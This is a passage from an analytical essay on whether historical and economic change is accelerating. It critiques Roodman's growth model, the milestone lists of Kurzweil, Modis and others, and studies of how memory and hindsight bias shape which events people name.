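Output figures depend on even more assumptions. Angus Maddison, the British economist whose estimates most people use, gave world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for various later dates. Roodman assumed a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For the years between these dates, up to 1500, he assumed income per person rose and fell with population. Multiplying income per person by population then gives output. The output series before the year 1 is therefore derived from the population series and an assumption about income, so it can't provide independent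 evidence of acceleration. The method also gets the direction of change wrong for the Black Death. Historians think the survivors in Europe became richer, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

The economist Brad De Long estimated early incomes from the relation between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His income estimates rise from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's fall from $467 to $453. De Long also multiplied the growth of output between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods. He made no such allowance for earlier centuries, although goods improved then too, and this makes the modern acceleration steeper.

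Interpolation causes a subtler problem. Suppose a compiler has population estimates for 10,000 BCE and the year 1 and fills in nine dates between them at a constant growth rate. A researcher who fits a curve to the result has eleven points that lie exactly on an exponential, but only two of them are independent estimates. Roodman avoided one widely used database, HYDE, partly for this reason. Yakovenko used it for all his figures before 1800, so the steady early growth he found may be partly a result of interpolation.

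Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues collected estimates from many sources, threw out those that looked badly wrong, and smoothed the rest repeatedly until they had 206 points from which they could calculate growth rates. Smoothing of this kind replaces each value with one from a simple curve drawn through its neighbours, so it spreads a sudden change over a longer period. It could not have created the enormous rise in growth after 1700, but it can make an abrupt acceleration look gradual, and Hanson and Kremer's followers disagree about which it was.

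### What survives the errors

HYDE's compilers put the error at 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1, 25 percent for 1700 and 5 percent for 1900. Roodman raised all the old figures in line with these margins, then lowered them, and *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. But that test moves every early figure in the same direction, and changing one figure by itself has a larger effect. Suppose there were 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE, 600 million in 1700 and 1.6 billion in 1900, and only the figure for the year 1 varied, by 75 percent either side of 200 million.

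| Average growth per year | 50 million in year 1 | 200 million in year 1 | 350 million in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to year 1 | 0.024% | 0.038% | 0.044% |
| Year 1 to 1700 | 0.146% | 0.065% | 0.032% |
| 1700 to 1900 | 0.49% | 0.49% | 0.49% |

Whether population growth accelerated between the first farmers and 1700 depends heavily on how many people were alive in the year 1, which nobody knows. If there were 50 million, growth sped up sixfold afterwards, but if there were 350 million, it slowed down.

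The evidence for an acceleration after 1700 is much stronger. Even if there were only 50 million people in the year 1 and as many as 750 million in 1700, population growth between those dates averaged no more than 0.16 percent a year. Even with the lowest estimate for 1900, it averaged at least 0.35 percent a year from 1700 to 1900. Growth therefore sped up whichever estimates within the margins are used, and this result doesn't depend on which inventions anyone considers important. The strong form of the hindsight argument, which holds that the acceleration is only a product of how history is told, is therefore wrong about the last three centuries.

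This evidence also weakens the continuity argument, which depends on a single process that has always been speeding up. Population growth may not have sped up for long stretches before 1700, and it has been slowing since the 1960s. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant rate for about 150 years. Continual acceleration describes a few centuries reasonably well, but it describes ten thousand years only if the early figures are right.

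### How likely the takeoff was

Even perfect figures would describe only one history. Roodman considered testing his model separately on continents that had little contact before 1500, but Eurasia dominates the world total, and the figures for the Americas are too few and too uncertain. He could instead run the fitted model many times from the same starting point to see how often growth took off.

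The result depended on how far back his data went. With data starting in 10,000 BCE, the chance that output would never take off was about one in six billion. With data starting a million years ago, it was 98 percent. Of 99 simulated histories, only one achieved sustained growth, and it took most of a quarter of a million years. The two versions have almost the same value of *B*, 0.55 and 0.52. An equation can therefore describe how growth accelerated without showing that the acceleration was inevitable.

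Roodman suggests two explanations for the second result. The model may be too simple, since it treats the eras before and after language alike and has no Malthusian mechanism to steady the population. Or the model may be roughly right, and humanity was lucky. In that case a takeoff in the record is unsurprising, because only people in a world that had one could write papers about it. The same selection problem affects the historian who picks the winning technique in 1960.

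The model is also a poor guide to how acceleration ends. In another simulation, Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources. Output still accelerated for thousands of years, slightly faster than before, because resources grew slowly at first. Then, as the explosion began, resources ran out and output fell to zero.

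## Lists of milestones and the curves drawn through them

A milestone list, unlike a population estimate, includes only the events that somebody thought important. Kurzweil and several of his critics nevertheless used such lists to measure how history speeds up, and they drew opposite conclusions from mostly the same dates.

### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", appeared in his 2005 book and runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. Complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

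On this line, each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time remaining until the present. The gaps add up to a finite time, as they did for the hypothetical inventions whose gaps kept halving, so people read the line as converging on a single date.

Kurzweil chose the events himself. His notes for the *Countdown to Singularity* chart cite papers on fossils and early humans, an encyclopedia and a computer museum's timeline. These sources can establish when the events happened, but not that they belong on the list.

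The blogger Kevin Drum, who already agreed with Kurzweil about artificial intelligence, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found it implied that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a log-log graph, because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He said the chart was only meant to show that change had accelerated. To look ahead, he used graphs with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones.

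Kurzweil was right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only to his own day. Drum's chart, which Kelly borrowed for The Technium, gives an absurd result because its time axis runs back from the present, which fixes the date of convergence in advance.

The Moscow scholar Andrey Korotayev therefore let the data choose the year. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used 27 milestones that Kurzweil had taken from Theodore Modis for a companion chart. He turned each gap upside down to get a rate of milestones per year, and the best fit was

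rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the date. Each gap is thus about half the time left until 2029, and the expected gap in 2005 is twelve years instead of a week. The curve is a hyperbola, though Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev does not expect an explosion in 2029. He thinks the date is more likely to mark a turning point, after which change slows down.

His formula accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation. But the gaps range from 45 years to six billion, and on that scale an error of a factor of two hardly affects the fit. The individual gaps vary from about a third to three-quarters of the time left. Modis dates the internet to 1995, and the formula puts the next four milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Someone who wanted to fill those places could probably do it with smartphones and a few advances in AI, but it's also possible to argue that nothing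 since 1995 has been important enough.

### Modis's bell curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) uses the same kind of data to argue that the acceleration is ending. He pooled thirteen lists with 302 dates, starting at the Big Bang, and grouped the dates into 28 milestones. He compared an exponential curve with a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. The logistic curve fitted somewhat better and implied that change had been fastest around 1990. The exponential curve implied that equally important turning points would be five days apart within 25 years.

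About twenty years later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of the milestones the exponential curve had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The logistic curve had predicted one around 2033. He has since decided that AI became a milestone in 2023, ten years before the logistic curve's date and fifteen years after the exponential curve's first date. That favours the logistic curve, although Modis was judging his own forecast and decided what counted as a milestone.

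Modis (2025) starts again in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, using only human history. He pooled 128 events and grouped them into fourteen milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. He then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the milestones, which peaks about now. He expects the next comparable milestone between 2050 and 2052, the one after that between 2085 and 2092, and increasingly long gaps thereafter.

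The height of the curve represents the complexity that each milestone adds to human affairs. Modis doesn't measure complexity directly. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so that

complexity added = importance / time to the next milestone.

He then assumes that all fourteen milestones are equally important. If each has an importance of 1,000, a milestone followed by a gap of 1,000 years adds 1 unit of complexity, and one followed by a gap of 100 years adds 10. Because the calculation depends only on the gaps between dates, milestones that get closer together produce rising complexity by definition.

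The table gives Modis's most recent milestones, with importance set at 1 so that the last column is simply one divided by the gap.

| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Complexity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1458 | 311 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1769 | 127 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 1896 | 55 | 0.018 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1951 | 44 | 0.023 |
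| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | 27 to 29 (forecast) | 0.035 to 0.036 (forecast) |

Because AI arrived in 2023 instead of 2033, the gap between the internet and AI shrank from 38 years to 28. This raised the complexity that Modis attributes to the internet by more than a third, although the internet itself had not changed. His measure works like one of Danto's narrative sentences, since it describes an event in 1995 by reference to one in 2023.

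The table also shows no slowdown before the forecast begins, since each of the thirteen gaps in Modis's list is shorter than the one before it. The recent gaps have just shrunk less steeply. The latest gap was 28 years, down from 44. If the gaps kept shrinking in that proportion, the next milestone would come around 2041 and the one after that eleven years later. Modis forecasts longer gaps because he chose a bell curve. He argues that complexity generally rises and then falls as a system becomes more disordered. When cream mixes into coffee, for example, the patterns are most intricate about halfway through. But the analogy doesn't show which half humanity is in, and Modis says that his forecasts depend heavily on the last six milestones.

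Modis admits that equal importance is an approximation. In 2002 he argued in its defense that milestones of great importance are comparable by definition. This does not follow. The ten richest people in the world are all extremely rich, but the first may have several times as much money as the tenth. If AI turned out to matter ten times as much as the printing press, his formula would have to include that ratio, which he has no way to supply.

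### Steady dates that seem to accelerate

The way Modis groups events can also create an apparent acceleration. He sorts them into time bins that get wider by a constant factor as they go back in time, then uses the peak of each cluster as the date of a milestone. Suppose exactly one important event happened every century for the past 10,000 years. If we put the events from 5,000 to 10,000 years ago in one bin, those from 2,500 to 5,000 years ago in the next, and so on, the average dates in the bins are 7,550, 3,800, 1,900, 950 and 500 years ago. The gaps between these averages roughly halve each time, even though the events were evenly spaced.

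Modis chose the bins in his 2002 study to match what he saw as clear clusters of milestones, and he could argue that a steady history would have none. But his early clusters are very broad. One milestone includes the wheel, writing, the Giza pyramid and the laws of Hammurabi, though Hammurabi came more than 1,500 years after the first writing. Grouping recent history as coarsely would put the steam engine, electricity, nuclear power, the internet and AI into a single milestone, leaving no crowding in the past three centuries for a curve to explain.

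Modis estimates the statistical error in his dates from the spread of each cluster, but he does not estimate systematic errors, and this would be one of them. He checked his result by repeating the analysis with only the 56 entries for events that occur at least twice in his data, and got nearly the same forecast. The check adds little support because those events had already largely determined the dates of the clusters.

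### Innovations per person

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, used a much longer list and found a much earlier peak. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, taken from a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. Huebner divided the number of events per year by world population. This rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth, and the curve he fitted to it peaked in 1873. He concluded that technology had reached about 85 percent of its economic limit. He also counted American patents per person, which peaked in 1916.

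Much of the decline comes from dividing by population. World population grew 3.77-fold during the twentieth century, so the annual number of innovations could have doubled and the rate per person would still have fallen by almost half. Huebner himself says the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Somebody alive in 1990 had to adapt to all the new inventions in use, however many people had produced them. Huebner's figures may be evidence that inventing had become harder, as the economists' estimate of falling research productivity also suggests, but not that life was changing more slowly.

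He also counted each entry in the book as one innovation. Bunch and Hellemans listed 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued that leaving out such minor improvements would make the decline steeper, which is true if recent entries are more often minor. But if they are, an entry from 1990 and one from 1850 don't measure the same thing. By 2024 his curve falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages. He warned against relying on exact dates, but the curve implies that people are now less inventive than they were at the best moments of the early Middle Ages, which is hard to believe on any reasonable definition.

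Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, objected that Huebner's list was subjective and pointed out that patenting had rebounded by 1999. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now takes place inside machines, where people don't notice it. Huebner answered that anything the chroniclers of technology fail to notice is probably minor. Smart's argument and Huebner's answer come from a New Scientist article, which a magazine reprinted as Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005). Huebner's answer relies on chroniclers to judge what is important, but a chronicler in 1712 could easily have missed Newcomen's engine. According to the blog post *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Modis agreed that exponential change could not last, but expected a long, slow decline that would mirror the rise.

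### Do independent lists agree?

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had chosen his events to fit the line. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They showed the same trend, so he concluded that it did not depend on his choice of events.

Kurzweil's fifteen lists were less independent than they looked. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that Kurzweil had taken all of them from two of Modis's articles. The Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied one list without dates, which Modis added. Another consisted of Modis's guesses. He thought the other twelve had heavily biased both of these lists. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others, so Kurzweil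 had counted the same evidence twice.

Of the twelve lists that Modis collected from others for his 2002 article, only Sagan's included the twentieth century. He added his own list partly to fill that gap, so the recent milestones, which matter most to a forecast, came largely from Modis, who was also making the forecast.

Modis's 2025 data are not much better in this respect. He reused Sagan's list, Boyer's list and one he had drawn up with a colleague, then added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. A language model learns from existing texts, including popular timelines, so its milestones are hardly independent evidence. Modis also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists looked at his list and suggested one or two additions each. He took this as tacit approval, but they might have answered differently if he had asked for their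 own lists before showing them his.

Korotayev offers a better case for independence. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list in Moscow at almost the same time as Modis compiled his near Geneva, and neither knew of the other's work. They shared no sources, and Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. Panov's list has 20 milestones and Modis's has 27, but only one has more or less the same name and date on both. Yet Panov's dates fit nearly the same hyperbola, with a singularity in 2027 instead of 2029. Korotayev sees this as a sign of a real regularity in evolution over billions of years.

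That conclusion is too strong, because the lists agree on the spacing of the milestones but not on which events count. If the regularity belonged to the events, one would expect better agreement about them. The way people usually compile long histories would explain the pattern just as well. When each gap is about half the remaining time, a list has between three and four milestones for every factor of ten in age. An author who gives similar space to the early Earth, the age of mammals, the Stone Age, ancient civilisation and modern technology will get close to that spacing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who made his own list, suspected that the fading of older events from memory produces the same spacing.

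The close agreement between 2027 and 2029 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only recent milestones can determine the date. Moving the singularity by a century changes the time between it and the Cambrian explosion by less than one part in a million. Modis and Panov both have a milestone in 1950 followed by one in the 1990s. Two physicists writing around 2000 could easily have agreed on those milestones without any law of evolution. Korotayev adds that von Foerster's population formula gives nearly the same year, but population stopped following that curve decades ago.

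### What a fair list would need

A fairer test would start with written rules for what counts as a milestone, how to date it and how many events to group together. People who didn't know which curve the researcher hoped to find would then apply those rules to every period. Dating needs particular care. Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its effects, which puts AI in 2023, though research on it began in the 1950s. Dating every milestone from its first working example would produce different gaps between them.

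The compilers would also have to judge importance separately from spacing, for instance by how many people adopted an invention within a century or by its effect on lifespan. With those figures, Modis's formula could at least give a surprising result, such as a century with many small inventions adding less than a century with a single large one.

Lists from earlier centuries would be more valuable still. In 1620 Francis Bacon named printing, gunpowder and the compass as inventions that had changed the world, but three milestones are too few for a curve. Longer lists from several periods would show whether compilers have always crowded their milestones into the recent past. Researchers could also use them to test whether the predicted date of a singularity stays fixed when it is calculated from events that earlier observers thought important.

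Patents are the nearest thing in this debate to a record made without hindsight, because an examiner has to decide whether an invention is new without knowing what will come of it. Huebner's count of American patents per person since 1790 does not follow any of the smooth curves very well. It rises to 1916, declines, and rises again in the 1990s. Changes in the law and in business habits also affect the count, and it gives a trivial gadget the same weight as a transistor. A patent count can also miss the most important inventions altogether. Newcomen never patented his steam engine, because Thomas Savery already held a patent that covered it.

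## How people remember the past and judge it in hindsight

People who list historical milestones choose from the events that later generations have remembered, and this alone might make a steady history look as if it were speeding up. In 2006, Schmidhuber listed his own turning points in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* and then gave reasons to distrust them.

### A list whose author distrusted it

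He began with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, and about two centuries later Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer. A century after that, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing, and half a century after that, Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web. If the intervals kept halving, the next upheaval would come by 2015 and the intervals would shrink to zero by about 2040.

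He then applied the same pattern to the past 40,000 years. He took a lifetime as 80 years, counted back from 2040 in powers of two, and found something important near each date. These are the later entries:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Farming, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3080 BCE | Sumer, Egypt, writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science, major Asian religions |
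| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic culture |
| 8 | 1400 | Largest Asian empire, guns, European printing, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, combustion engines, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

He allowed each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, but some of the events fall outside that margin. The Reformation began in 1517, 117 years after its listed date of 1400, and 10 percent of the time between 1400 and 2040 is only 64 years. The entry for 520 BCE includes the Indian origin of the zero, although Indian mathematicians first wrote down rules for calculating with zero in the seventh century CE.

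The entries also changed while the dates stayed the same. A later version of the list, in the paper *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), added the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers to the entry for 1960 and the peaceful end of the Cold War to the entry for 2000. Both additions are sensible, but someone who can find sensible events for dates he has already fixed could probably have done the same for dates with a different spacing.

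Schmidhuber admitted that he very much wanted to see the convergence and that, since he was born in 1963, he should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. This might lead him to find patterns that suited his wishes and ignore others. He also described his turning points as the subjects of the major chapters in history books, so his list may reflect how people write history books as much as history itself.

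### The view from 1525

Kurzweil had tried to answer the charge of bias by combining lists from several authors. Schmidhuber objected that these authors were all contemporaries and presumably shared a bias, and he imagined how history might have looked to a historian in 1525. Printing reached the West in about 1444, Europeans rediscovered America 48 years later, in 1492, and the Reformation followed about 24 years after that. The second gap was half the first. If the gaps had kept halving, they would have shrunk to nothing in about 1540, another 24 years later.

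This kind of result is easy to get. Take any three events in which the second gap, *g*₂, is shorter than the first, *g*₁. If the gaps keep shrinking in the same proportion, the series converges

*g*₂² / (*g*₁ − *g*₂)

years after the third event. For the historian in 1525 that is 576 / 24, or 24 years. Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and Guglielmo Marconi sent his first wireless signals in 1895. The gaps are 32 and 19 years, so communications should have reached their singularity in about 1923. If three events fall at random, the second gap is shorter than the first half the time, and anyone with a few dozen events to choose from can find many sets of three that converge.

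The historian of 1525 is imaginary, however, and Schmidhuber picked the three events himself, nearly five centuries later. He acknowledged that a real historian of the time would also have counted events that are now mostly forgotten. He added that there have always been prophets who think the end is near, because important events always seem to accelerate towards one's own time. That may explain some of them, but others had different reasons. Astrologers who expected a great flood in February 1524, for example, based their forecast on a meeting of the planets in Pisces.

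### How forgetting imitates acceleration

His explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to periods of the past that double in length the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, although the second period is twice as long. Only a few memories from each period remain.

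A small calculation shows what this does to a list. Suppose that *r* important events happen every year, always at the same rate, and that the chance of people remembering an event of age *a* is *c*/*a*, where *c* is a constant. To find how many events they remember from between *a* and 2*a* years ago, multiply the rate by the chance and add up over the period:

∫ (*r*·*c*/*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *a* to *x* = 2*a*, equals *r*·*c*·ln 2.

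The result does not depend on the age *a*, so every doubling of age contains the same number of remembered events. The table uses one event a year and *c* = 10.

| Years ago | Events that happened | Average chance of being remembered | Events remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 50 | 13.9% | 7 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 6.9% | 7 |
| 200 to 400 | 200 | 3.5% | 7 |
| 400 to 800 | 400 | 1.7% | 7 |
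| 800 to 1,600 | 800 | 0.9% | 7 |

A list of the remembered events has fewer than one per century from the oldest period and about fourteen per century from the most recent. History seems to have sped up sixteenfold, but only because people have forgotten more of the older events.

On this rule the remembered events crowd towards the day the list is made, whereas published lists usually converge a few decades later. A small adjustment accounts for that. Compilers may hesitate over very recent events because they can't yet tell which ones matter. Suppose the chance of inclusion is *c*/(*a* + *b*), where *b* is a fixed number of years. An event from year *t* has age *Y* − *t* for someone compiling a list in year *Y*, so the list will contain

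*r*·*c* / (*Y* + *b* − *t*)

events per year. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite *b* years after the list is made. Korotayev's formula for the milestones that Modis published in 2002 has exactly this form, 2.054 / (2029 − *t*). A perfectly steady history would produce it if *r*·*c* were 2.054 and *b* were 27 years.

Under the adjusted rule, someone compiling the list with the same habits in 1902 would have found a singularity in 1929, and someone compiling it in 1802 would have found one in 1829. Those habits could produce the mirage Kelly describes, in which the singularity keeps moving ahead of the observer.

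Schmidhuber mentions a second rule that he considers similar, in which the memory given to everything older than *n* years is proportional to 1/*n*. Taken literally, this rule is steeper, because each doubling of age would get half as much memory as the more recent one before it, and the distant past would nearly vanish from the list. He offers no data for either rule.

### What people name when someone asks

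Psychologists have studied what people think of when asked about world history. James Liu, a psychologist in New Zealand, and his colleagues published a first study in 2005, with six Asian and six Western samples. More than two-thirds of the events and people that respondents named belonged to the previous hundred years. *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (Liu, Paez and colleagues, 2009) describes a repeat of the survey with nearly 1,600 university students in twelve more countries, including China, India, Russia, Brazil, Turkey and East Timor.

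The students answered two open questions. The first asked which five people born in the last 1,000 years had the most impact on world history, good or bad. The second asked which seven events they would teach as the most important in a seminar on world history. On average, 72 percent of the events and 78 percent of the people came from the twentieth or twenty-first century. Only 7 percent of the events came from the nineteenth century. The share of recent events ranged from 62 percent in Russia to 96 percent in East Timor.

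People tend to name recent events more than older ones, a pattern called the recency effect. It was strong even in countries with very long histories. None of the ten events Indian students named most often predated the First World War, and only three on the Chinese students' list predated the twentieth century. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tend to name the founding of their present state rather than of their civilisation. They also cite the idea that families pass on vivid memories for about 80 to 100 years, or three to four generations.

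School lessons cannot be the whole explanation. The September 11 attacks were among the ten most frequently named events in nine of the twelve countries, though they were too recent to be in most of the students' textbooks. The East Timorese students showed the strongest recency effect, even though war and unrest had often interrupted their schooling. The researchers attribute much of this to mass media and word of mouth.

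Some of the emphasis on recent times may be justified, because far more people have been alive recently. If important people were spread evenly over the past thousand years, about 10 percent would belong to the period since 1900. But because the population has grown, that period contains roughly 40 percent of all the years that people lived in that millennium. If each year of human life were equally likely to produce somebody important, the right share would be 40 percent. The students' figure was 78 percent, so population growth might explain a good part of the effect but probably not all of it.

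The surveys also fit the equal-shares rule badly. When the students answered, between 2003 and 2006, the nineteenth century was roughly 100 to 200 years in the past. By the rule, it should have supplied about as many answers as the period 50 to 100 years before the surveys, which includes both world wars. But the Second World War alone came first in ten of the twelve countries, and every student in the Ukrainian sample named it. People evidently remember a few enormous events very well for decades, which a smooth formula does not capture.

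A 2006 study by James Pennebaker, Darío Páez and Jean-Claude Deschamps comes closer to the pattern Schmidhuber had in mind. They asked people in countries including Spain, Switzerland and the United States for the most important events of the last 10, 100 and 1,000 years. Techio, Bobowik and colleagues summarise the results in *Social representations of history, wars and politics*. Three of the ten leading events of the millennium came from the latest century, three of the century's ten came from the latest decade, and at least four of the decade's ten had happened within the past year.

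Whichever period the researchers asked about, three or four of the ten events fell in its last tenth, where an even spread would put one. Real acceleration could explain this for the millennium, but is unlikely to explain it for the decade. An exponential acceleration strong enough to put three of the millennium's ten events in its last century would put only about one of the decade's ten events in its last year. A hyperbolic acceleration could put four there, but only if the singularity had been due about four months after the survey. It is much more likely that people were naming what had recently been in the news.

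Even here, the equal-shares rule fits only roughly. If people remembered equal numbers of events from 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 years ago, about two-thirds of the millennium's leading events would come from its last century. Only three in ten of the leading events named by Pennebaker's respondents did, while 72 percent of the answers from Liu's students were events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The two figures measure different things, since the Second World War appears once in a list of leading events but is counted in Liu's percentage every time a student wrote it down.

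### Students and compilers

Students who write down seven events in a few minutes have a different task from Modis or Kurzweil, who consulted reference works. They also named different kinds of events. War and collective violence made up 48 percent of the events in the 2009 study, and politics another 27 percent. The Industrial Revolution reached the top ten in only six countries and the Moon landing in three. The order of the questions may have mattered too. Liu and colleagues point out that the students named people before events, and that thinking of Hitler may have reminded them of the Second World War.

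Techio and colleagues tried a different method that is closer to a compiler's. They gave 1,179 students in Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Portugal, Spain, Guinea-Bissau and Cape Verde a printed list of 40 events and asked them to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. The recency effect became much weaker and less consistent:

| Event | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 6.2 |
| Second World War | 5.9 |
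| First World War | 5.7 |
| French Revolution | 5.6 |
| American War of Independence | 5.2 |
| Iraq War | 5.1 |
| Vietnam War | 4.7 |
| Thirty Years War | 4.2 |

The French Revolution outranked both the Vietnam War and the Iraq War, although the Iraq War was the most recent conflict on the list. People seem to name recent wars when they have to search their memories, but to recognise the importance of older and slower changes when somebody reminds them. This suggests that a careful compiler working from history books would favour recent events less than the students in Liu's surveys did.

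But the printed list also depended partly on memory. Most of its events were there because students in at least two earlier samples had named them often, and the researchers added a few that they thought people had overlooked, such as the printing press. An event that nearly everybody had forgotten was therefore unlikely to be on the list for people to rate. A compiler who works from reference books has the same problem, because their authors have already left out most of the past.

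A compiler's age may also affect which milestones they choose. The psychologists Jonathan Koppel and Dorthe Berntsen asked people how old somebody would be when the most important public event of their lifetime happened. About 80 percent chose an age between 11 and 30, according to The New Republic. Koppel suggested that people generalise from their own lives, in which they expect the most important things to happen in youth. If compilers do the same, a sixty-year-old will tend to choose milestones from 30 to 50 years ago, and a younger compiler will tend to choose later ones. This could partly explain why the milestones on published lists do not crowd right up to the dates the lists were finished, but nobody seems to have compared compilers by age.

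### Knowing how it turned out

The recency effect concerns which events people name, while hindsight bias concerns how likely they think an event was once they know it happened. Psychologists can measure hindsight bias by comparing people who know an outcome with people who do not.

In one of the experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, students read a short passage about the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. The passage described the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, but not the result. Some students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told the others that one of these outcomes had occurred, and then asked them how likely each of the four had been. He told different groups different outcomes, so most of them received a false report.

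| Outcome | Estimate without a report | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Every outcome seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to the students who believed it had happened. They also changed their minds about which details in the passage mattered. Someone who thinks the Gurkhas won will pay more attention to their knowledge of the hills, while someone who thinks the British won will notice their discipline and equipment. This change in what seems relevant is probably the most important result for milestone lists, because a person compiling one who knows that computers came to matter will find the steps that led to them more relevant than other events.

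In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. In a third experiment, he asked students what others who had not heard the outcome would have said, and found the same error. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher chances than they had to the events they believed had taken place.

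Later researchers have found the bias many times, though it is not very large. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, so the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who do not. Jieying Chen and colleagues found the bias again in 2021 in a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's work.

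These figures support only a moderate version of the hindsight argument. Even the students who believed that the British had won gave the other outcomes a combined chance of 43 percent, so they still took the alternatives seriously. Hindsight bias also explains acceleration less well than the recency effect does. It can make the series of inventions from the printing press to the computer look inevitable, but an inevitable series could just as well have equal gaps. To make the gaps shrink, whoever compiles the list has to leave out more of the distant past than of the recent past.

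People can reduce the bias with some effort. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people who had to explain how a scientific study might have come out the other way were less inclined to think its result had been obvious. Morson's sideshadowing is much the same exercise, so the finding gives historians a practical reason to write about what might have happened.

### Lists and counts

Forgetting alone could therefore produce curves like those Kurzweil and Modis drew, but this does not show that important events happened at a steady rate. The number of events on a list depends on both how many happened and how many of those people remembered. If the chance of being remembered falls with the square root of age, people are half as likely to remember an event from 400 years ago as one from 100 years ago. Forgetting would then explain only part of the crowding of events near the present,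 and important events would really have become more frequent. Nobody has measured how quickly people forget inventions, so a milestone list on its own can't show how much of the acceleration, if any, is real.

Counts made at the time do not depend on what people remember later. Sweden, for example, began compiling national population statistics in 1749 from parish clergy's records of births and deaths. Records like these are part of the evidence that population growth rose after 1700, and neither the recency effect nor hindsight bias can explain that rise.

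The separation is less clear for earlier periods, because physical evidence disappears as well. Archaeologists estimate past populations from the number of dated remains, but older remains are scarcer partly because they have had longer to decay. In 2009 Todd Surovell and colleagues measured this loss by comparing dated volcanic deposits on land with the traces of eruptions in Greenland's ice, which preserves a much fuller record. The deposits became rarer with age along a curve similar to the adjusted memory rule, with a fixed number of years added to the age. Archaeologists can use that curve to correct their counts, but compilers of milestone lists cannot make the same correction because they have no comparable record of forgotten inventions.

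## Whether the acceleration could have gone otherwise

The acceleration after 1700 was real, but it may have been luck. If so, the continuity argument is right about recent history, but that history is no reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

### Sensitive and insensitive outcomes

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem treated contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a marble balanced on the ridge of a roof lands in the front garden or the back, depending on a push too slight to notice. Every movement of both marbles has a cause, so a contingent outcome need not be random. A necessary outcome need not have a purpose either, since gravity and the shape of the bowl are enough to bring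 the marble to the bottom.

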